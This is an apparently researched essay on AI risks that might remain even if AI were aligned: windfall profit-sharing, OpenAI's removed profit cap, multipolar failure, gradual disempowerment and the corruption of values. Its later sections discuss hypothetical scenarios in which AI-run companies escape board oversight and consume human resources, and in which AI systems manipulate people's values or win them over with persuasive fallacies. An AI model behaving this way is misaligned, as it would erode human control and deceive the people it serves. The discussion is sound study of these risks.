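A promise costs a company little if the company will probably never have to keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but after discounting for the long wait and the 99 per cent chance of owing nothing, the promise cost about $650 million in 2019. They noted that this was only about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. This comparison makes the Clause look more expensive than it is, because the $650 million covers every future payment while the donor's gift was for a single year.

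In return, the company might find it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, and governments might be less inclined to seize its assets. These benefits would begin at once, but the company would bear the costs decades later or never.

Companies have less reason to sign the Clause if they are more likely to owe money under it, so the opportunity to secure their promise could disappear quickly. By the same calculation, the promise would cost about $170 billion if the windfall were ten years away instead of 41 and the chance of it were 10 per cent instead of 1. The researchers recognised this risk and called the project time-sensitive.

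Competitors may have another reason to sign a windfall clause early. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applied the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues and found that, when no company is clearly ahead, a suitable clause can in theory guarantee full safety and raise every company's expected payoff.

The two-team race described earlier shows how this could work. With no sharing, both teams cut their safety level to one half, and each expects a payoff of a quarter of the prize. If the winner instead gives away a third of the prize and the loser values the gift at its full worth, winning is worth two thirds of the prize and losing is worth one third. A team that cuts safety slightly then gains no more from its better chance of winning than it loses from the extra risk of disaster, so both teams stay fully safe and each expects half the prize.

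This would happen outside the model only if the losing company valued what the winner gives away and the gift were large. The first condition is plausible if the company cares about the public, but less so if it only wants the profits. Under the illustrative rates, a firm gives away a third of its profits only when those profits reach about 19 per cent of world output.

### Would it pay?

A company that came to regret its promise might try to get round it. O'Keefe and colleagues considered several methods:

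- It could book the profits in a subsidiary. The contract could therefore count the profits of the whole group, wherever it earned them, so moving them abroad wouldn't help.
- It could pay the money to shareholders first. This would be illegal, because a company has to allow for what it owes before it pays dividends.
- It could sell its AI to a firm that hadn't signed. The sale price would count as profit, so the distributor would still receive its share.

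Investors and employees could also go elsewhere. If signing the Clause reduces what a company can pay its investors, they may prefer a rival that hasn't signed, and the most public-spirited company may fall behind. O'Keefe and colleagues thought the Clause might not be worth pursuing if it couldn't avoid creating these incentives. Their best answer was to give the distributor shares rather than cash, so that the company could still raise money by offering new investors a prior claim on its profits. But this would not stop a company's leading researchers from resigning to found a new one that hasn't signed.

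*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, warns that even if the contract is well written, a court might award damages instead of ordering the company to do what it promised. It recommends a special class of shares because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique, and the distributor couldn't buy those shares anywhere else.

The company would by then be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and it could bribe or threaten officials and use its AI in the lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to the same AI. These measures would help against a company that still obeyed judges, but not against one that had acquired the kind of power that Dafoe feared.

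### Who should spend it, and why not a tax?

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the distributor to spend the money effectively, answer for its decisions, treat the public's wishes as legitimate and keep the companies willing to sign, but they recognised that these aims conflict. Giving everyone cash is easy to understand, and the money is hard to steal. However, O'Keefe and colleagues cited a finding by the charity evaluator GiveWell that malaria prevention does more good for the same money. A board of experts might choose malaria prevention, while an elected board might prefer cash. Companies might want a say in the spending, although one purpose of the Clause is to limit their influence.

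Governments could instead tax the windfall, and an elected government already has a claim to decide who receives it. The researchers accepted that taxation is often more legitimate and might be harder to avoid. But a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority, and a tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. At the American corporate rate of 21 per cent, the firm in the example would owe up to $420 billion, about twice as much as under the Clause. If the government spent this only on Americans, each would receive roughly $1,200.

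Competition between countries could also limit taxes. Dafoe asked whether AI companies would move to wherever taxes were lowest, forcing countries to undercut one another. He thought a global tax system might prevent this, or that AI companies might depend too much on a particular place to leave. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the Clause as a middle way, given the concern that taxation may not be enough. The Clause makes more sense as a supplement to taxes, since governments can collect more money, but the Clause can send money to countries that have no AI company to tax. O'Keefe and colleagues did not want it to replace taxation, and suggested that a fair global tax should supersede it.

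"The Windfall Clause" acknowledges that its proposal would share a company's profits but not control over its AI. A company could honour the clause in full and still decide alone how to use that AI.

### What happened to OpenAI's cap

OpenAI's limit on investors' returns is the closest a leading AI company has come to adopting a Windfall Clause. OpenAI (2019) created a "capped-profit" company controlled by its original nonprofit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create far more value than it would owe to investors and employees.

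OpenAI expected later investors to have lower caps, and according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* it negotiated each investor's cap separately. The post quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was a single-digit multiple. A commenter on *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans* calculated that if the company was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, the first investors would reach their cap at a valuation of $300 billion. The comment also quotes a 2023 report in *The Economist* that a rule change would raise the cap.

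OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring abolished the cap. According to the company's *Our structure*, every shareholder now owns ordinary stock, whose value rises with the company's and has no upper limit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent. Microsoft holds about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors hold 47 per cent. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

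Whether the nonprofit gained from this depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old rules allowed investors and employees to receive a total of at most $1 trillion. If the company had $1 trillion to pay out, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but its 26 per cent share now gives it $260 billion. If the company had $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap and would now get $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant is worth. Leaving the warrant aside, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if the total payout is below about $1.35 trillion, and worse if it is higher.

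Investors strongly influenced the change. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reported that SoftBank could have reduced its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured. This supports the worry that limiting investors' profits makes it harder for a company to raise money. The restructuring also shows how easily a company and its own nonprofit can rewrite a promise between them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over the terms for nearly a year, but the people who might have benefited from a windfall had no vote on them.

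The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held, though the restructuring was only two months old. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society from the risks of AI. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so it is much less independent than the distributor O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind.

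OpenAI has considered other ways to spread ownership. In July, The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported that the company was exploring a 5 per cent stake for the US government. A stock market listing would let members of the public with savings buy shares, but Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026) reported that Altman had put the listing on hold in September. A government stake would benefit Americans first, so neither plan does much for the countries that Dafoe expected AI to leave behind.

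### Can sharing wait?

Perhaps none of this needs settling yet. Nobody knows which companies will earn the profits or how large those profits will be, and heavy taxes now might delay technology that could make everyone richer. Compensation also becomes easier as output grows, and people might design a better system with the help of aligned AI than they could today.

Workers who wait for a share of the wealth may have less to bargain with later, because a strike puts pressure on employers only if they need the strikers' labour. Korinek and Stiglitz pointed out that industrialists had reason to support public education because they needed skilled workers, and that wages eventually rose for almost everyone. That reason may disappear once machines are smart enough, and by then the owners may be rich enough to resist redistribution through politics. Korinek and Stiglitz thought workers would be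 right to distrust innovators who promise to share once they are rich enough but always say they are not rich enough yet.

People who do no work can still have political power. Pensioners receive a large share of public spending in many democracies, partly because they vote. Dafoe cited a study of 17 European countries in which people whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to support redistribution. As long as elections decide who governs, workers who lose their economic value could still vote for a share of the profits.

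O'Keefe and colleagues described two earlier windfalls that suggest how much it matters who receives such wealth. Norway saved its oil profits in a public fund, now worth over $1 trillion, for present and future citizens. In the Belgian Congo, a mining company made so much money from uranium for the first atomic bombs that in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Unlike Norwegians, the Congolese could not vote their government out of office. Two cases prove little, but they suggest settling who has a right to share in the profits before the profits arrive, though the exact rates can wait until people know more.

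## If everyone had an aligned AI, could the outcome still be bad?

Some researchers thought that even if AI companies shared their profits, nobody seized power, and everyone had an AI that did what they asked, the ways these people and systems treated one another could still lead to a world that nobody wanted. In the cases that Critch and Krueger described, everybody may lose, whereas a dictator or a monopolist at least gains from the harm he does.

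### From one user to billions

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* sorts the ways people delegate tasks to AI by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved. A shopkeeper whose AI does her accounts is single/single delegation. If she also directs a fleet of delivery robots, that is single/multi. A divided town council that shares one AI planner is multi/single, though an institution counts as a single person if it is united enough. A stock exchange where thousands of firms trade through their own software is multi/multi.

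Most research on catastrophic risks from AI had studied one AI system working for one person. Critch and Krueger expected that arrangement to end quickly once an AI was powerful. Outsiders would want a share in controlling it. Its builders might disagree about how to use it, since they may never have discussed what to do with a system they weren't sure they could build. They could also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories would try to reproduce whatever they had seen it do.

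Perhaps people would manage this as they have managed other technologies. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. The engineers who run the internet's basic protocols have coordinated for decades without a formal hierarchy. As reasons for pessimism, Critch and Krueger cited the automated-trading crash of 2010 and the First World War, in which generals sent men against machine guns with outdated tactics.

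They also asked readers to imagine that in ten years half of humanity could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance enormously, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase enormously. To the faster half, the 14 years it took to agree on the ozone treaty would feel like 14,000. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that people could make good rules in time for a world of very fast AI, even if they would eventually make them.

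Critch and Krueger didn't predict which view would prove right, but they recommended solving the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before people needed the answers.

### When nobody needs people

The same report lists four social conditions that would make a fatal mistake with AI more likely. One is the unsafe race between developers. Another is a breakdown in discussion of the danger, for example because people have stopped listening after too many false alarms, or because the subject has become partisan, as climate change has. The other two, displacement and enfeeblement, could arise from AI that works well.

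Displacement begins with companies that run without staff. An idealist might set one up to make finance more transparent or a supply chain more efficient. Similar companies follow in manufacturing, and eventually in mining, oil and forestry, until they can supply one another with everything they need. People then have nothing to offer that these companies need, so they can't influence them through trade.

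Critch and Krueger thought such an economy would probably kill people as a side effect. People need particular air, water, food and temperatures, whereas machines can already work under the sea and on Mars, so most large changes to the Earth would be worse for people than for machines. Once the economy no longer depended on people, their surroundings would have to be protected deliberately, and no single person or company would be responsible for doing so.

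This differs from the loss of wages, because a company's human shareholders can still buy food and object to poisoned air. Humanity as a whole could lose its bargaining power only if the companies had no human owners, or had owners who could no longer control them. Critch and Krueger's account of what would follow from this is much more convincing than their account of how it would happen.

Enfeeblement means people become physically or mentally weaker because AI does things for them. A pupil whose AI writes every essay may never learn to construct an argument, although the AI has done what the pupil asked. Critch and Krueger worried that a weakened society would mismanage the dangerous technologies it inherited. They wanted researchers to track attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills, so that people would notice a decline. Existing research on the internet's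 effects was of limited help because most of it observed people without running experiments, which makes it hard to tell what the internet caused.

Russell had raised the same danger in *Human Compatible*. Each generation has had to teach the next how to run civilisation, and he estimated the total effort so far at around a trillion person-years. Once machines have the knowledge, a person may reasonably decide that years of study aren't worth the trouble. If everybody decides this, nobody will be able to run civilisation without the machines, or tell whether the machines are running it well.

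An AI that served people's informed preferences, in Gabriel's sense, might sometimes decline to help, as a good teacher does. But a student who wants an essay finished can choose an AI that will finish it, so a company that sells the stricter AI may lose customers.

### The argument of November 2020

In his essay, Critch turned these worries into an argument about what would happen after companies learned to align powerful AI with individual users. It has four steps:

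1. Companies will sell such AI rather than keep it to themselves. Sales bring in money and data, hoarding looks antisocial, and politicians will be happier if the technology is shared.
2. As people and organisations put it to use, society will become far more complicated, unless humanity works very hard to keep it simple. People will find it harder to follow important developments, or to hold the world economy to account for their happiness and survival.
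3. Events will also move too quickly for people to monitor, so algorithms will have to hold other algorithms to account.
4. People could in principle agree to slow down instead, but existing legal norms aren't developed enough to manage such an economy stably.

Critch thought existing law was still much better than the replacements computer scientists tend to suggest. One weakness of existing law is that courts find it easier to punish a harm when one party is responsible for it.

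Suppose 1,000 farmers draw water from the same underground supply, and each has an aligned AI adviser. Pumping more would earn a farmer £100 and do £200 of damage, but the damage is spread evenly over all the farms, so that farmer bears only 20p of it. Each AI correctly advises its farmer to pump more. When all of them do, each farmer gains £100 and loses £200. Every farmer ends up £100 worse off, even though each AI has served its user and no farmer has done any other more than 20p of harm.

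Critch proposed that researchers prepare for the rules that society would eventually want. Companies can easily dismiss a demand for accountable AI systems as impossible if a method for making them accountable is ten years away, but this is harder if the method already exists. He was especially hopeful about computational social choice, the study of how algorithms can combine many people's wishes into a group decision. He opposed leaving such questions to future AI, because people who had not studied them could not check its answers.

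One commenter objected that many demands for regulation are bad, for instance because established companies often capture their regulators and use the rules to keep out competitors. Critch replied that he didn't favour whatever rules people demanded. He valued Europe's data protection law, despite its faults, because it had led governments to start deciding what technology companies may do with personal data.

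The essay also made a more provocative claim, that contributions to alignment research generally do little for human survival, because better alignment lets companies release powerful systems sooner and so leaves less time to negotiate treaties. Its table of scores gave preference learning, a central part of alignment research, one of the lowest marks.

### Christiano's question

In a comment on the essay, Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain even if people could align AI, but asked which of them technical research on many users and many systems would solve. He argued that if somebody can align an AI with one person, two familiar routes to a decent society are open. Companies and governments can use the same methods to build AI that serves them as organisations, and AI systems that represent individuals can take part in markets and democracies, as people do now.

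Christiano responded to each step of Critch's argument. If society becomes too complicated for people to follow, they need AI that can understand it for them and act on what they want, which is a problem of aligning an AI with its user. If the law can't cope with much smarter actors, those actors can work on improving the law at the same time. Christiano thought it very important to improve institutions directly and to make AI relatively better at tasks that help society choose well, but he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do most of this work.

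In the farmers' case, the AIs could notice that everyone was losing money and negotiate a limit on pumping. A good adviser would recommend the deal, because each farmer would be £100 better off than if they all pumped more.

Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on each person's ability to get things done doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might bring a destructive outcome sooner. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users. He thought other people should be able to see what a system is doing, and that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise they would fight over what it is doing, which would add to the pressure to compete.

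This reply is good but incomplete. A farmer has little reason to sign an agreement if a neighbour's AI might be hiding a second well, and making that AI more loyal to the neighbour doesn't reassure him. He needs some way to inspect the neighbour's system or its pumping records. Aligning an AI with its user doesn't ensure that others can inspect it, because the user may not want them to.

But Christiano could say that a farmer who wants the deal will want an AI that can prove it is complying. Critch partly accepted this, allowing that an extremely well-aligned AI might redesign itself to be easier for others to trust, because its user would benefit. He preferred to make AI easy for others to trust from the start, and thought this necessary to bring the risk of existential catastrophe below 1 to 3 per cent.

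Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how better alignment research affects the products companies release. Critch's view was roughly that a company launches an AI as soon as it is reliable enough, say 8 out of 10. Better research gets it to 8 sooner, but the released product is no more reliable. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company launches when its AI's scores for reliability and speed add up to 12. If research raises reliability from 6 to 8, the company can launch with a speed of 4 instead of 6, so the product comes out earlier and is also safer.

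Neither persuaded the other. Christiano suspected that they mainly disagreed about how large the various risks are, and said that an argument about their relative size was the main thing that would change his mind. Critch already considered problems other than misaligned individual systems the most likely source of catastrophe, but he had not yet described how they would cause one.

### The Production Web

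In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021), Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. In the first, companies adopt software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It works so well that it replaces most of the managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, forming what Critch calls a production web, and people get cheap goods and generous retirement packages.

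Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and since prices are low, nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

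Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure drives each version. He compared this to friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others, so the group arrives no matter who is in front. He called such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning it continues even if somebody interferes with one participant, and it doesn't matter much who performs which step.

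If Critch was right, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take its place. People would have to reduce the pressure itself. He thought this was valuable, and arguably necessary, in addition to making individual systems care about human survival.

Kosoy objected that the story did not need a new explanation, because the management software harms the people who own it and so looks misaligned in the ordinary sense. Christiano raised the same objection, asking why a company would try to maximise production if it was aligned with its shareholders, and at what point that purpose disappeared if every machine in the company was meant to benefit them. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening, and why, if oxygen was running out, the machines wouldn't work as hard to secure it as they did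 to build factories.

In Critch's most specific answer, a company's AI chief executive at first holds regular meetings with the board, which corrects its mistakes. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to stop holding them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to keep holding the meetings, but a company that did so alone would be at a competitive disadvantage, and the boards fail to reach an agreement. Critch cited competition law as one obstacle.

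This answers Christiano's question about the board meeting, but it also changes the story, because by the end the companies are no longer fully aligned with their owners. Critch was willing to call them misaligned, though he objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, since even rare failures add up over enough uses. The Production Web therefore gives a reason why people who knew how to align their AI might choose to do it less well, as a developer in a race might. It doesn't show that disaster could strike while every AI stayed perfectly aligned.

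How far companies would go in neglecting people depends on what it costs to look after them. Christiano thought the cost would be tiny compared with the output of an advanced economy. If companies that spent a little on human needs grew at 9.9 per cent a year and the rest grew at 10 per cent, the rest would take about 760 years to become twice as large. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a large advantage early on. If caring for people cut growth from 10 per cent to 5, the companies that didn't would be twice as large in 15 years. Neither offered evidence about which figure was closer to the truth.

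Kosoy thought aligned AI might solve the bargaining problem too. People could ask their first AI systems to design more cooperative ones, and each system would have reason to become cooperative if there was even a small chance that others would do the same. She wanted more research before relying on this. But Critch had written in his essay that machines that become very good at cooperating with one another may find it easier to leave people out.

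One of the 2021 stories describes a war that doesn't depend on misaligned companies. Two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons, and each promises to retaliate with everything it has. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. In one version the machines launch the weapons, and in the other human officers launch them on the machines' advice. The false report is a technical failure, so better engineering would make this war less likely. But the war kills everyone only because both countries had chosen to deter each other with threats of massive retaliation.

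### Losing influence without losing a fight

Four years later Krueger returned to the subject with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others. *Gradual disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these institutions have needed people's work to function. The importance of that work is easy to miss because every economy and state so far has depended on it.

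| | Why it serves people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want | AI does the work, and people have a smaller share of the money to spend |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out | AI systems create and pass on ideas, so a harmful idea no longer needs healthy followers |
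| State | Governments need citizens' taxes, labour and military service | AI pays for the government, staffs its offices and enforces its laws |

Labour has received about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI took over most work, both figures could fall a long way. The decline might start before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to do a job in ten years has less reason to train for it, and an employer has less reason to teach her, so there will be fewer skilled people to hire by then.

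Kulveit and colleagues compare states funded by AI profits to countries that live on oil. A government that gets its money from oil rather than taxes has less need to listen to its people, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. AI profits could have the same effect on many more governments.

The cultural argument has the least evidence. Its best example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and developers trained later models on this text. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, another company's model. The harm was small, but the pattern had spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

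People might try to use one institution to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could move the problem rather than solve it. Citizens would depend on the government for income instead of funding it through their taxes, so it would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them. The companies could also spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion.

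Kulveit and colleagues believe that either of two outcomes could occur even if each AI system followed its instructions, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent them. People might remain comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, while having less and less say in what the economy produces or the government decides. Or they might become unable to afford land, energy and food, because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably.

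### Would people really let it happen?

Many of Christiano's questions about the Production Web apply here too. If AI systems are aligned, somebody owns the money they earn and can spend it on food before anyone spends it on more computers. The worse outcome is easiest to imagine if AI systems own property themselves, which Kulveit and colleagues think some may, or if the human owners are so few that their spending leaves everybody else out. The second case would be the concentration of power that Dafoe and Kosoy feared, but without a coup.

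A future in which people are comfortable but powerless seems more compatible with aligned AI. A minister may ask an AI what law to pass, how to write it and what the existing law means, and get honest answers each time. After some years, the minister may be unable to judge the advice without asking another AI. No AI has disobeyed, but the minister's consent now has little effect on what happens. Whether this is a catastrophe depends partly on how good the advice is. Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an enormous loss even if everyone lived well, because humanity could no longer direct its own future.

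The comparison with oil states is also partly encouraging. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has lived partly on oil for decades without neglecting its citizens. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in the state's source of income if they are in place first. But Norway still needs Norwegian workers, soldiers and officials, so it has never faced the full change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

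*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in their account and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It observes that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. This is a large assumption, because mass unemployment could bring strikes, bans or a collapse in the demand that pays for new AI, and any of these might slow progress while people still had the power to change course. A slow decline gives people more time to object than a sudden takeover does, but less reason to object on any particular day, especially if prices are falling and the AI is pleasant to deal with.

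Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money these systems spend unsupervised. These figures could help settle the question, but the reasons behind them would matter as much. If boards handed over decisions because they liked the results, and took some back when they didn't, Christiano's confidence in ordinary institutions would look justified. If boards kept giving up checks they said they wanted, because their competitors had given them up, that would be the bargaining failure Critch described.

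## Which leftover problems got the attention, and which were neglected?

Researchers who thought problems would remain after alignment wrote far more about some of these problems than others. Ten texts from 2018 to 2020 give an idea of the pattern. Seven have come up already: the Oxford forecasts of malicious use, OpenAI's Charter, Dafoe's agenda and his 2020 essay, Russell's *Human Compatible*, Critch and Krueger's report, and the Windfall Clause. The other three are Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which sets out the idea of structural risk; the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk; and Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

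In the table, "main" means a text argues about a problem at some length, and "named" means it mentions the problem as a danger but says little more. A dash means the text does not treat the problem as a danger in its own right. "AI conflict" is harmful conflict between AI systems that serve different people. "Corrupted values" covers any way AI might change what people believe or care about for the worse. "Moral status" is the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter for their own sake.

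| Text | Misuse | Concentrated power | Racing | Distribution | War | AI conflict | Corrupted values | Moral status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Main | Named | – | – | Named | – | Named | – |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Named | Named | Main | Main | – | – | – | – |
| Dafoe, 2018 | Named | Main | Main | Main | Main | Named | Named | – |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Named | Named | Main | Named | Main | – | – | – |
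| Russell, 2019 | Main | Named | Named | Main | Named | – | Named | – |
| Ord, 2020 | Named | Named | Named | Named | Main | – | – | Named |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Named | – | Main | Named | Named | Main | – | – |
| O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020 | – | Named | – | Main | – | – | – | – |
| Clifton, 2020 | Named | – | Named | – | Named | Main | – | – |
| Dafoe, 2020 | Named | Named | Main | Named | Main | Named | Named | – |

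The marks are judgements made for this comparison, and another reader would change some of them. Ten texts are also a small sample, and Dafoe wrote or co-wrote half of them.

Misuse, concentrated power, racing, distribution and war each appear in at least eight of the ten texts. AI conflict and corrupted values each appear in only four, and corrupted values are not a main subject of any text. Moral status appears only in Ord's book, which mentions the danger that people might replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling.

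Dafoe's 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, are similar. They list 20 political challenges from near-term AI, including inequality, surveillance, monopoly and shifts in military power. Alignment is one of the 20. None is about what people might owe to AI systems, though this is less surprising in a list about the near term.

### What the researchers thought was neglected

Some researchers said at the time which problems they thought their colleagues were overlooking. In his agenda, Dafoe contrasts accidents, in which a particular AI system does something undesired, with what he calls systemic risks, which emerge from many agents competing and cooperating. He considered systemic risks relatively neglected.

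Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that people who sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm. When one of Uber's self-driving cars was involved in a fatal crash in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. Less pressure would have helped, and better engineers might have too.

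The crash is a good argument for studying incentives, but it is not an example of a danger that would survive alignment, because the car did not do what its passengers wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other historical example fits better. Europe's railways worked as intended, but some historians think they helped to cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

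Critch gave each of ten areas of AI research two scores out of 10, one for how much it helped human survival and one for how neglected it was. He called the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping AI reliable when conditions change | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
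| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems together | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding harm outside the task | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Making an AI's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6 | 3 | 2 |
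| Computational social choice | Combining many people's wishes | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch explained many of the neglect scores by asking whether companies had a reason to do the work anyway. Preference learning scored 1 because advertisers had always needed it. Robustness would never be neglected for long, because a company can't sell a product that fails whenever conditions change. Interpretability was still fairly neglected, but he expected companies to take it up once it helped them develop products faster. He thought side effects would remain neglected, because the law does too little to address shared harms like the one in the farmers' example.

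Accountability had no such commercial support, and the field was tiny. Critch compared technology companies with drug companies, most of which must prove that they can handle a synthetic virus safely before they develop one. They must then follow standard procedures and let outsiders inspect them. But a technology company could develop a dangerous AI in private under its own rules. He hoped that researchers who studied how to hold an AI product accountable would start asking for accountability from the companies too.

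The scores only partly support the idea that people were neglecting the most useful work. The five areas that Critch rated 6 or higher for helpfulness average 5 for neglect, and the other five average 4.2. Agent foundations was the most neglected area, and he thought about half of the work on it took place at a single small institute, but he gave it only 3 for helpfulness. The contrast between preference learning and accountability fits the idea, but those two areas are at opposite ends of a list that follows it unevenly.

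Critch also scored only areas where groups of researchers were already publishing results, so a problem that nobody had turned into a research area got no score, however neglected it was.

### Could an aligned AI corrupt people's values?

Wei Dai's 2018 post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* described one such problem. Image-recognition software can fail on a slightly altered picture, like the stop sign in the Oxford forecasts, or when conditions differ from those it was trained on. Wei Dai suspected that human values have the same weaknesses. People's moral judgements may be sensible in a small range of familiar situations and close to random outside it.

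If so, an AI that sincerely tries to help could damage the values of the person it serves. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adjust. It might offer them pleasures they can't resist, as some video games and social media already do. It might answer a moral question with an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

A more capable AI could make this worse. Suppose a user wants the most convincing answer to a moral question, and the AI considers 1,000 arguments. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being a fallacy that this user would find more convincing than any sound argument. If the AI picked an argument at random, it would mislead the user 1 per cent of the time. But the chance that the 1,000 include at least one such fallacy is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. If they do, an AI that picks the most convincing argument will pick a fallacy.

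An AI that misled its user by mistake would still be aligned in Christiano's sense, so this is a leftover problem.

Wei Dai's second problem is deliberate manipulation. If many people have powerful AI, each has a reason to use it for their own benefit to change other people's values, even when the others lose more than the manipulator gains. Attack looks easier than defence because an attacking AI can easily check whether its target has accepted a new belief, and so can learn what works. A defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. A person could refuse all contact with the outside world, but would then miss conversations that might improve their views.

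People who are sure of their values would have an advantage in such a contest. A fanatic can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind. Someone who is still unsure what is right can't do this without giving up the chance to find out.

One commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong if those same values are the standard for judging. Wei Dai had no full answer, but thought some values were clearly more arbitrary than others. Values that someone learned in childhood, or can defend with deep philosophical reasons, seem less arbitrary than values produced by a cosmic ray striking the brain. He thought values stretched far beyond familiar situations were more like those produced by the cosmic ray.

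### What Christiano and Shah replied

Christiano agreed that people judge badly in some situations, and that thinking well about values is much harder than manipulating them. He described his disagreement as mild and a matter of degree, about how important each problem was and how much progress extra work would bring. He was in favour of other people working on problems with human judgment. But he had worked on intent alignment for years and built up knowledge that was hard to pass on, so he thought his own time was better used there.

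Shah doubted the comparison with image recognition. People can reason explicitly and notice when something is odd, and this ability has served them well in environments very different from those they evolved in, whereas an image classifier fails on pictures almost identical to ones it gets right. Wei Dai answered that reasoning can fail too, and mentioned Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as cases where some people had exploited others' weaknesses. An AI could search for such weaknesses much harder than any propagandist. Shah agreed on balance that extremely persuasive wrong arguments probably exist, though he still thought the case was less clear than for software.

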